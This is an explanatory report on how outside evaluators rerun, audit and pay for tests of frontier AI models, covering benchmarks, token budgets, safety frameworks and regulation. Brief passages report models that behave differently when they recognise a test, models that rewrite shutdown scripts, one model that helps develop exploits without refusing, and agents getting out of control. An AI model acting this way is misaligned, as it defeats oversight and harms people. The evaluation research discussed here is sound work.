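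On SWE-Bench Verified, a standard benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 ± 2.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 ± 1.5%, a gap of almost five standard errors. The gap is therefore not confined to PortBench, which Z.ai could say is not a standard benchmark because nobody outside CAISI can see the questions. Z.ai has a better defence in the words "under similar token consumption". Two models with the same maximum budget may use different numbers of tokens, so a strict test of Z.ai's claim would have to compare them at equal use.

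The assessment also shows why an evaluator should try the developer's settings. For the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai with instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. An evaluator who had tried only a plain prompt might have accused Z.ai of exaggerating. CAISI also served the model in an 8-bit format because Z.ai appeared to do the same for its own users. It checked that the compression did not seriously harm performance by reproducing Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026.

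Limited access to a model can reduce how much an evaluator can conclude. When UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot had released the weights, the way the model was hosted restricted them to a selection of cyber tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) bases the model's overall cyber rating on one benchmark with 41 tasks, so the rating has a wider margin of error than those of the other models.

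### What a faithful rerun can't detect

A rerun repeats any mistakes in the original test. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, both sites use the same wrong answers, and their scores can still match exactly. A rerun also doesn't show whether the questions measure what the developer claims. A model may pass a test of short hacking puzzles and still be unable to attack a company's network, or the reverse.

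Training on the questions is just as hard to detect, because a model that has memorised the answers will reproduce them at the second site too. Evaluators usually add new or secret questions and look for a drop in score, but a drop alone proves little. V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified and 44% on the secret PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini had a similar drop, from 73% to 41%, so PortBench may simply be harder. To find contamination, the evaluator needs new questions of the same type and difficulty as the old ones, and at least one model that can't have seen either set.

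Some models recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of cases it takes for ordinary use but only 2% of those it recognises as tests, and it recognises 90% of tests. Every evaluator who repeats the test will measure about 3.8% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%). Concordia AI audited its logs and found frequent signs of recognition on two safety tests, Agentic-Misalignment and Shutdown-Resistance. It advises caution in interpreting those results. The 40% figure for rewritten shutdown scripts is therefore hard to translate into a risk in real use, and it is unclear whether it is too high or too low.

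A rerun also covers only the subjects the developer chose to test. Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber abilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads. Someone who checked only Z.ai's claims would have tested none of these. CAISI did test them, and GLM-5.2 never refused to help on ten tasks that involved developing working exploits. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models.

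Other risks lie outside the released model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and depend on whether its monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to a warning. Apollo cites the Hugging Face incident, one of the 2026 cases in which AI agents got out of control, as one that a test of the finished model couldn't have caught. Apollo was becoming an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument about timing can be judged separately from that interest.

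### What companies have promised

A developer could commit in advance to letting outsiders repeat its safety tests. The natural place for this commitment is its safety framework, which is its policy for identifying and responding to dangerous capabilities. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

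The study's main findings are about commitments in general, not replication alone, but they show how few commitments a frustrated evaluator could cite. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. All of them scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without a measurable threshold. If a company says its model is below the threshold for severe risk but never gives that threshold as a number, two evaluators can rerun its tests, get identical scores, and still be unable to tell whether the claim is true.

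Companies may do more than they promise, so low scores don't prove that they behave badly. They could also promise more without inventing anything new. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54%.

### From reruns to audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a much broader check. Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims using confidential information, including the model's internals, training processes, internal records and interviews with staff. They would look at the whole organisation, including its information security and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. They would also choose their own measures of success instead of only confirming the company's.

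The proposal has four assurance levels. At the lowest, which matches current best practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and says the top two aren't yet feasible. Several of its contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits.

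One of its recommendations is that an audit's conclusion should state the conditions under which it is valid, and expire when they no longer hold. Doing the same would improve ordinary reruns immediately. A rerun could carry a note such as "valid for these weights, this system prompt and these safeguards," so readers would know that a test of V4 Pro 0424 provides little evidence about version 0813.

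The paper recommends that audit procedures be automated and reproducible wherever possible. Portable evaluation software helps with that part of an audit, but it can't interview staff or discover that a company ignored a warning.

Some developers have begun to let evaluators work inside the company. In September more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

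Embedding also threatens an evaluator's independence, because the company decides whom to invite back. A rerun from outside largely avoids this problem. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the Forum's own standard doesn't address this pressure, and that its check on employment misses recent jobs at the company and pending job offers. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that such access produces useful results. A practical answer is for the embedded evaluator to record which tests it ran and release those that aren't dangerous, so that someone with no access to lose can repeat them.

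### Whether companies act on findings

An accurate finding has limited use if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports that governments, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers extracted 1,120 findings and identified 211 as adverse results about a named model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks. Of those 211, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

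The researchers found no specific and proportionate response from the company for 154 of the 179 (86%). Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those led to binding action.

The 86% is probably too high as an estimate of how often companies do nothing, because a response counted only if the company documented it publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding. A developer that quietly retrained its model after reading a report would count as not having responded. But an outside reader can't tell a silent repair from no repair until someone tests the model again.

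The Belfer study recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, correcting the problem and verifying the correction. A rerun is well suited to verifying the correction. If an evaluator finds that a model helps with exploits in all ten tasks it was tested on, and the developer says it has fixed the problem, the evaluator can run the same tasks on the new version. The evaluator should also add new ones, in case the developer trained the model to refuse only the originals.

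### Rules in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that these companies can show compliance by signing the code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria. The code also treats reproducibility as part of a rigorous model evaluation. This gives officials grounds to ask a developer for the settings and code behind a score, but it doesn't give universities or journalists a right to receive them.

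Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The Commission therefore doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill for a rerun, but it still needs the staff and equipment to carry one out. The result would also have to survive a challenge from the company's lawyers, and a gap of 1.5 standard errors is too small for that.

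California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company with a vague framework may therefore be safer from fines than one that commits to a numerical threshold.

### The voluntary American framework

In the United States, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary system for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or approval before release. National security agencies build a classified benchmark. If a model exceeds a classified threshold, the government asks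 the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to its first selected partners.

According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House finished the framework by its August deadline. The public knows little about its contents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents about it, despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department why CAISI had, according to press reports, removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

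On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a second voluntary arrangement, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, identifies as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a line in the accord that leaves open making these steps law later. In November, ABC News reported that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance.

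An auditor who reports to the board may well find serious problems, but neither arrangement requires anyone to publish enough for an outsider to repeat a test.

### Secret tests and public ones

There are good reasons to keep at least part of a national security benchmark secret. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data and the dangerous ones out of circulation. It also hides the exact threshold, which a developer could otherwise use to aim for a score just below it. Some of the best questions may also draw on classified knowledge.

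The main argument for public tests is that evaluators make mistakes. In the 2024 pilot, faults in the set-up lowered Singapore's GSM8K score from 96.2% to 89.9%, and the institutes found them only by exchanging logs. If a classified test had a similar fault and a threshold of 93%, a model that should have triggered government action would not have done so, and nobody outside could have noticed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly criticizes the executive order for having the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch errors.

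Published results also help people who will never rerun an evaluation. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) presents publication as a way to preserve America's competitive edge. A company choosing between an American and a Chinese model can use CAISI's comparison without seeing any PortBench questions.

Most of the dispute is easier to resolve if the questions, the method, the threshold and the results are treated separately. The case for secrecy is strong for the questions, weaker for the method, and weaker still for the results, except where attackers could use a result to choose a model. CAISI's report on V4 Pro comes close to a sensible compromise, since it names the agent, the token budgets and the chips, and withholds only the questions in its private benchmarks. DeepSeek still can't check its PortBench score,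 but it can see how CAISI ran the evaluation.

For tests that must remain classified, the Federation proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and work with the agencies involved. Their agreements with the government restrict other work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation accepts that the extra step would take time and resources. If the assessors also had to repeat the tests on each model, they would need software they could install and run within the 30 days.

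## What testing costs and who can afford it

An outside evaluator with the right software still has to pay for the model's tokens, the machines, the specialists and the security. A shared framework mainly cuts the cost of setting up a test, which the evaluator pays once per benchmark, but most of the other costs recur with every new model.

### What shared software saves and what it leaves

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a public comparison of AI agents that runs many benchmarks through one harness. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) estimates that setting up one agent benchmark could take a person a week before HAL and takes hours with it. At an assumed $4,000 for a week of an engineer's time, setting up HAL's nine benchmarks without the harness would have cost $36,000, almost as much as the project spent on its first full comparison (about $40,000).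 But an evaluator who repeats the comparison with nine new models saves nothing more on set-up and has to pay for the model usage again.

Debugging also costs each team less when many teams share the fixes. The HAL team fixed bugs in the library that connects its harness to different companies' models, and repaired several scaffolds that broke when OpenAI removed an option from its interface. Training costs fall too, since a tester who learned Inspect at one institute can use it at the next. But expensive mistakes still happen with shared software. A data leak in one of HAL's scaffolds for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, invalidated the results, and the team discovered this only after paying for the runs.

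A framework can't replace experts. When the American telecommunications agency NTIA asked for comments on AI accountability, respondents pointed to a shortage of qualified evaluators, computing power and money, according to the agency's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024).

Good test material can cost more than the computing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a request to the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each would become a weaker test once somebody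 published it. One AI company suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would cost the evaluator less but shift some of the risk to the owners of the systems the model searched.

Security is also a continuing expense. On 1 October 2026, more than two years after releasing Inspect, UK AISI published an update on changes to the security of its evaluations and the work that remained.

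### A budget for one test

For a test of agents, the maximum cost of model usage is the number of tasks × the number of attempts × the token cap × the price per token. The third joint exercise gave each agent ten attempts at 79 Intercode hacking challenges, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. One model could therefore use at most 79 × 10 × 2.5 million, or 1.975 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million, that comes to $9,875. Testing more models or raising the cap multiplies the cost:

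| Models | Cap per attempt | Maximum tokens | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 million | 1.975 billion | $9,875 |
| 5 | 2.5 million | 9.875 billion | $49,375 |
| 1 | 50 million | 39.5 billion | $197,500 |
| 5 | 50 million | 197.5 billion | $987,500 |

The $5 price is only a round number. HAL's $40,000 paid for about 2.5 billion tokens, or $16 per million. The large study behind Harbor-Index, by Shi and colleagues, used 226 billion tokens for a little over $300,000, or about $1.30 per million. The two projects used different models, and model prices vary widely. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $15 with Claude Opus 4.1. For a million output tokens, the prices were $0.40 and $75.

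Actual costs are lower than the maximum because an agent that solves a task stops early. Suppose 60% of attempts end after 0.5 million tokens and the other 40% run to the cap. The average is then 1.3 million tokens per attempt, and the test costs about $5,100. If the evaluator raises the cap to 50 million tokens and the same 40% still fail, the cost rises to about $80,000, almost all of it spent on failed attempts. Cutting attempts from ten to five would halve the cost, and in the joint exercise the last five attempts added little precision.

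Some evaluators run out of time before money. Axios reports that testers often share one interface with a usage limit before a model's release, and that some now get days with a model instead of weeks. If the limit were one million tokens a minute, the one-model test could take up to 33 hours with the lower cap and up to 27 days with the higher one.

### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost

HAL's first full comparison covered nine models and nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, each of them one agent's attempt at one task. The average cost was less than $2 per run, but the range was wide. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, lists what it cost to take one agent through a whole HAL benchmark. These are some of the figures:

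| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing software) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 |

With two more coding benchmarks, the median costs total $790 and the highest costs total $7,630. A university group can probably pay $790, but it will have more trouble paying for the most expensive models, whose developers often make the most important claims.

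Spending more to run an agent doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) points out that on Online Mind2Web, one agent reached 40% accuracy for $1,577 and another reached 42% for $171. Kapoor and colleagues found that setting a model to reason harder lowered its accuracy in most of their comparisons. Reporting only accuracy hides both facts, so HAL publishes accuracy and cost together.

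HAL ran each configuration only once, so its scores are noisy. Hugging Face estimates that eight repetitions would raise the total from $40,000 to about $320,000. Other benchmarks are expensive even without repetition. In PaperBench, agents have to replicate 20 machine learning papers, and testing one agent costs about $9,500. OpenAI made a version for groups that can't afford this. It costs about $4,200, but it checks the agent's code without running the experiments, so it can't show whether the agent reproduced the results.

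### Larger budgets change the measured ability

The token cap greatly affects cost and can also change the conclusion. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures hacking ability by time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model has an 80% chance of solving. When the institute raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated horizon of the best models rose from about two hours to 14. Around 8% of the tasks needed at least 10 million tokens before any model solved them.

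Suppose a government decided to act when a model's horizon passed eight hours. Even if both ran the test correctly, an institute that could afford only the lower cap would report that the model was below the threshold, while one with twenty times the budget would report that it was well above.

Low token caps cut off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens, and a week-long one takes billions. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed cap can make progress look slower than it is. Among models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The third joint exercise may have found almost no effect from raising the cap because it used older models and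 only doubled the cap.

More tokens don't help on every task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
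| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Tokens matter on the two software benchmarks despite the small gains there. Evaluators already use large token budgets for these benchmarks, and AISI reports a gain of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, all the models had stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because the sample had only 12 tasks and the gain varied widely between models.

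The study's method also favoured large budgets. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and on most benchmarks a task counted as solved if any of them was right, so the score could never fall as the model used more tokens. In half of the attempts, the software told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Real hackers get similar feedback, because an exploit either works or doesn't. People who ask a model an expert question usually get no such feedback, so the higher figure overstates what they would gain.

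An evaluator doesn't need a separate run for every budget. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded, so one run at the highest cap also gave the scores at all lower caps. They then checked whether the score was still rising at the end, using this formula:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the score in percentage points, and g is the expected gain from ten times as many tokens if the recent trend continues. If a model scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 62% at 50 million, g is about 6.6 points, so the evaluator should report the 62% as a lower bound on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat when g is below 1.

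### Smaller tests

Older benchmarks with simple questions are easy to shrink. Hugging Face cites a method that cut MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks, and those tasks overlap less.

Ndzomga shortened eight agent benchmarks by keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. The information a task gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of agents that solve it. This is 0.25 for a task that half of the agents solve and 0.05 for one that 5% solve. The method removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The rankings stayed close to those from the full benchmarks, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 for the best selection methods. But predictions of the actual scores got much worse when the agents were unlike those used to choose the tasks, explaining as little as 54% of the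 variation in scores, down from 90%.

A reduced test of this kind suits an evaluator who wants to know roughly where a new agent ranks. It can't confirm a developer's claim that an agent scores 80% on the full benchmark. Even for rankings, about one pair of agents in ten came out in the wrong order in the hardest condition, and mistakes are most likely between agents with similar scores. The rule is also a bad choice for safety tests, because it removes the tasks that almost no earlier agent could solve, and success on one of those would be the clearest sign of a new dangerous ability.

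How much an evaluator can save by running fewer tasks differs greatly between benchmarks. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of tasks that would preserve the ranking of agents that operate a computer through its screen, keyboard and mouse. On OSWorld, 50 of the 295 tasks were enough, which cut the evaluation time by 85%. On its successor, OSWorld 2.0, the same method needed 52 of 63. An evaluator can't know the saving in advance, because someone must first pay to run many agents on the full benchmark.

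Harbor-Index lowers the cost of testing by using only 82 of the 6,627 tasks that Shi and colleagues ran through Harbor's adapters. One run costs between $4 and $293, depending on the model and scaffold. The full study ran 16 combinations of model and scaffold on all 6,627 tasks three times each, which cost more than $300,000, or about $6,250 per run. In most cases, a Harbor-Index run is therefore at least 20 times cheaper.

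But a score on Harbor-Index doesn't estimate a score on the full set. Shi and colleagues kept only tasks on which three leading models succeeded in at most a third of their attempts, then removed the faulty ones. The best result so far is 28.0% (23 tasks), from GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.7% (17 tasks). If the runs were independent, that gap would be only 1.1 standard errors, so a single run can't show which of the two is better. The selection may also have disadvantaged the companies that made the three models used for filtering, because it kept only tasks that their earlier models mostly failed.

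Shi and colleagues also found that three well-chosen tasks per benchmark reproduced the ranking of their 16 combinations with an average correlation of 0.92. A high correlation was easier to reach because the models ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and such large differences are easy to detect. On CyberGym, the security benchmark, the correlation was only 0.75.

Another way to save money is to keep all the tasks and repeat them less often. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free addition to Inspect that stops repeating a task, or a group of tasks, once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. *Knowing When to Stop* reports a trial with 200 tasks and ten repetitions of each. Across nine settings, optstop removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs without changing the conclusions.

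Cutting 97% of the 2,000 runs leaves about 60, fewer than one per task. That may be enough to estimate an average, but it could miss the one dangerous task a model can do. The software therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. Its public trials used question sets and writing tasks, not agents that work for hours, and it saves less when the evaluator planned few repetitions. An evaluator can first check whether it would have reached the same result on a finished test.

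Reusing other people's results is the cheapest option. IBM Research reports an estimate of up to $370,000 for reproducing the aggregated scores in the Every Eval Ever database, excluding agents, reasoning models and repeated runs. Anyone can look up those scores for free. Reused scores work well for background comparisons, but an evaluator who reuses a developer's own score hasn't checked it.

### Do shared tools spread the power to test?

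Portable evaluation software arguably helps smaller organizations by lowering the cost of entry. A university, a small developer or a poorer country's institute can download a framework that it could never have paid engineers to build. A small developer can also run the same public tests as OpenAI and show its customers scores that can be compared with OpenAI's. Jan Batzner, a leader of Every Eval Ever, expects fuller records to help small model providers in particular, according to IBM Research.

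Portable tests may also make it easier to change suppliers. Suppose a hospital keeps 300 of its own questions as an Inspect task, which it can run on any company's model. If a cheaper model does equally well, the hospital can switch or use the result to negotiate a better price. Switching may still require it to rebuild other software.

Other government institutions have already adopted Inspect, according to the AI Security Institute. The joint exercises are less encouraging, since the published records show no model runs by Kenya. Free software doesn't guarantee that a country will run its own tests. It is unclear from the records whether Kenya lacked money, hardware or staff, or whether the institutes had divided the work that way.

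Shared software could instead strengthen the largest companies, even though it is free, if it makes regulators and customers expect such tests from everyone, because testing has fixed costs. A set of tests that costs $100,000 takes 10% of the revenue of a developer that earns $1 million a year, but 0.001% of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion.

Large developers also pay less for the same test. An outsider who tests a closed model usually pays the company under examination the list price for tokens. The developer only has to cover its own running costs, and it sets its own usage limits. The EU's code of practice addresses part of this problem by asking developers of models with systemic risk to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). For the test with a maximum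 cost of $197,500, free access would save far more than shared software would.

Evaluators also depend on a few companies for computing power. HAL ran its agents on hundreds of virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and CUA-Speedrun runs every test on Modal. Aggarwal and colleagues chose a single cloud because it removes differences between sites, but it also gives the cloud company influence over the test's price and availability. Moving a model to different chips takes more work and can change its answers.

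Access to unreleased models may matter more than any of these costs. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this is why testing periods are short, access is limited and benchmarks are expensive. An evaluator on good terms with a company gets experience with new models that a newcomer can't buy, and that experience makes it the obvious choice for the next test.

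So far these are arguments about markets rather than measurements of them. Hugging Face warns that evaluation could become concentrated inside the companies that build the models, but its evidence is about prices and doesn't show that the number of independent evaluators has fallen. The article also recommends Every Eval Ever, a format its own team uses, as the remedy. IBM Research reports that five companies account for 23 of the 24 systems with the most evaluations in the database. This figure reflects which models evaluators choose to test, and those companies may simply make the models that most people want to know about.

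Better evidence would come from counting the organisations that publish agent evaluations each year, and from checking whether customers with portable tests change suppliers more often than others. Until then, the safest conclusion is that shared tools make small tests much more accessible but do little to make the largest ones so.

### Depending on one framework

A problem with Inspect matters more as more evaluators use it. A member of METR's technical staff, quoted by the AI Security Institute, calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. If METR, Apollo Research and several governments all use the same faulty scorer, their matching results don't independently confirm one another.

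Inspect is also vulnerable to funding cuts, because the British government pays for much of the work on it and a future government could stop paying. The open-source licence would let others copy the code and continue, but someone would have to maintain it, because AI companies change their interfaces often enough that an abandoned framework would soon stop working with new models.

Whoever maintains a framework controls its default settings and decides which contributions to accept. A new default for retries or answer length could unintentionally change thousands of scores. Outsiders currently have some influence. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, founded Meridian Labs, and hundreds of people have contributed code.

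Control of evaluation software can pass to an AI developer, as the case of Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing AI applications, shows. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was acquiring Promptfoo and would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents at work. Webster and D'Angelo, who founded Promptfoo in 2024, confirm the agreement in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*. They write that more than 350,000 developers have used Promptfoo and that teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500 rely on it. Reports that OpenAI "bought" Promptfoo are right about the deal, but the purchase had not yet closed when it was announced.

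Both companies promised that Promptfoo would remain open source. This gives users some protection, because they can keep the current version and inspect later ones. But OpenAI could still put its best engineers on the features for Frontier, or support its own models sooner and better than its competitors'. The announcements contain no evidence that it has done either. A business that uses Promptfoo to choose between OpenAI and another supplier should still check a sample of the results with a second tool.

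The same precaution works for Inspect and costs little. An evaluator can keep the tasks and correct answers in plain files, save a copy of the framework version used for each published score, and write a second, independent scorer for the stored answers. Running perhaps 5% of the tasks in another framework would also catch some faults in the prompts and tools.

### Paying evaluators without letting developers choose them

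Developers choose and often pay their evaluators, a problem that free software can't solve. Respondents to the NTIA consultation worried in 2024 that companies might capture the auditors they hire, and the agency favoured more federal support for independent audits.

One possible solution is a common fund for assessors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes one that is managed independently, partly because competitors that pool their money directly can run into antitrust law. Assessors would need a record of adversarial testing and strong internal security. These conditions are reasonable for people who will handle dangerous systems, but they favour organisations that have already had access to such work. The article also calls for professional rules and governance, on the grounds that funding alone isn't enough.

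*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. A developer could then no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. The memo compares this system with financial audits, where an independent board under government oversight accredits the auditors of public companies.

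The memo somewhat overstates the problem when it describes safety claims as relying entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. CAISI, which DeepSeek didn't choose, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro from its public weights. But the description is close to the truth for closed models before release.

The proposal faces several objections:

- **Companies can stay out.** A developer that expects a bad result has the strongest reason not to opt in. The government could make participation a condition of selling to federal agencies, but the scheme would then be voluntary mainly for companies that don't need those contracts.
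- **The clearinghouse could come to depend on its largest contributors.** If three companies pay most of the fees and can leave at any time, the pressure that auditors now feel would move to the clearinghouse. Commitments to pay for several years would reduce it.
- **Accreditation has fixed costs too.** A university team of three may be unable to afford the paperwork and secure facilities. Accrediting evaluators separately for low-risk and dangerous subjects would keep more of them in the market.
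- **Neutral assignment can send the wrong expert.** Few organisations can test a model's knowledge of biological weapons. The clearinghouse would have to choose among those qualified for each subject, and sometimes there may be only one.
- **Politicians could interfere.** The memo itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. A body that the government oversees isn't fully protected from the same influence, even if private auditors do the testing.

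Singapore has chosen a more limited scheme. The AI Verify Foundation accredits private firms that test other organisations' AI systems, according to Roy Choudhury's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*. Accreditation helps customers find a competent tester, but it doesn't by itself stop them from choosing the most lenient accredited firm.

The clearinghouse's most useful feature is its neutral assignment of auditors, because none of the technical savings can provide that. Whether the scheme would help small developers depends on the fees. A flat fee would burden them most, while a fee proportional to revenue would make the largest companies pay for most of the testing. The fees would have to cover model usage and security as well as the auditors' time, or only auditors with their own money could afford to run the large-budget tests.
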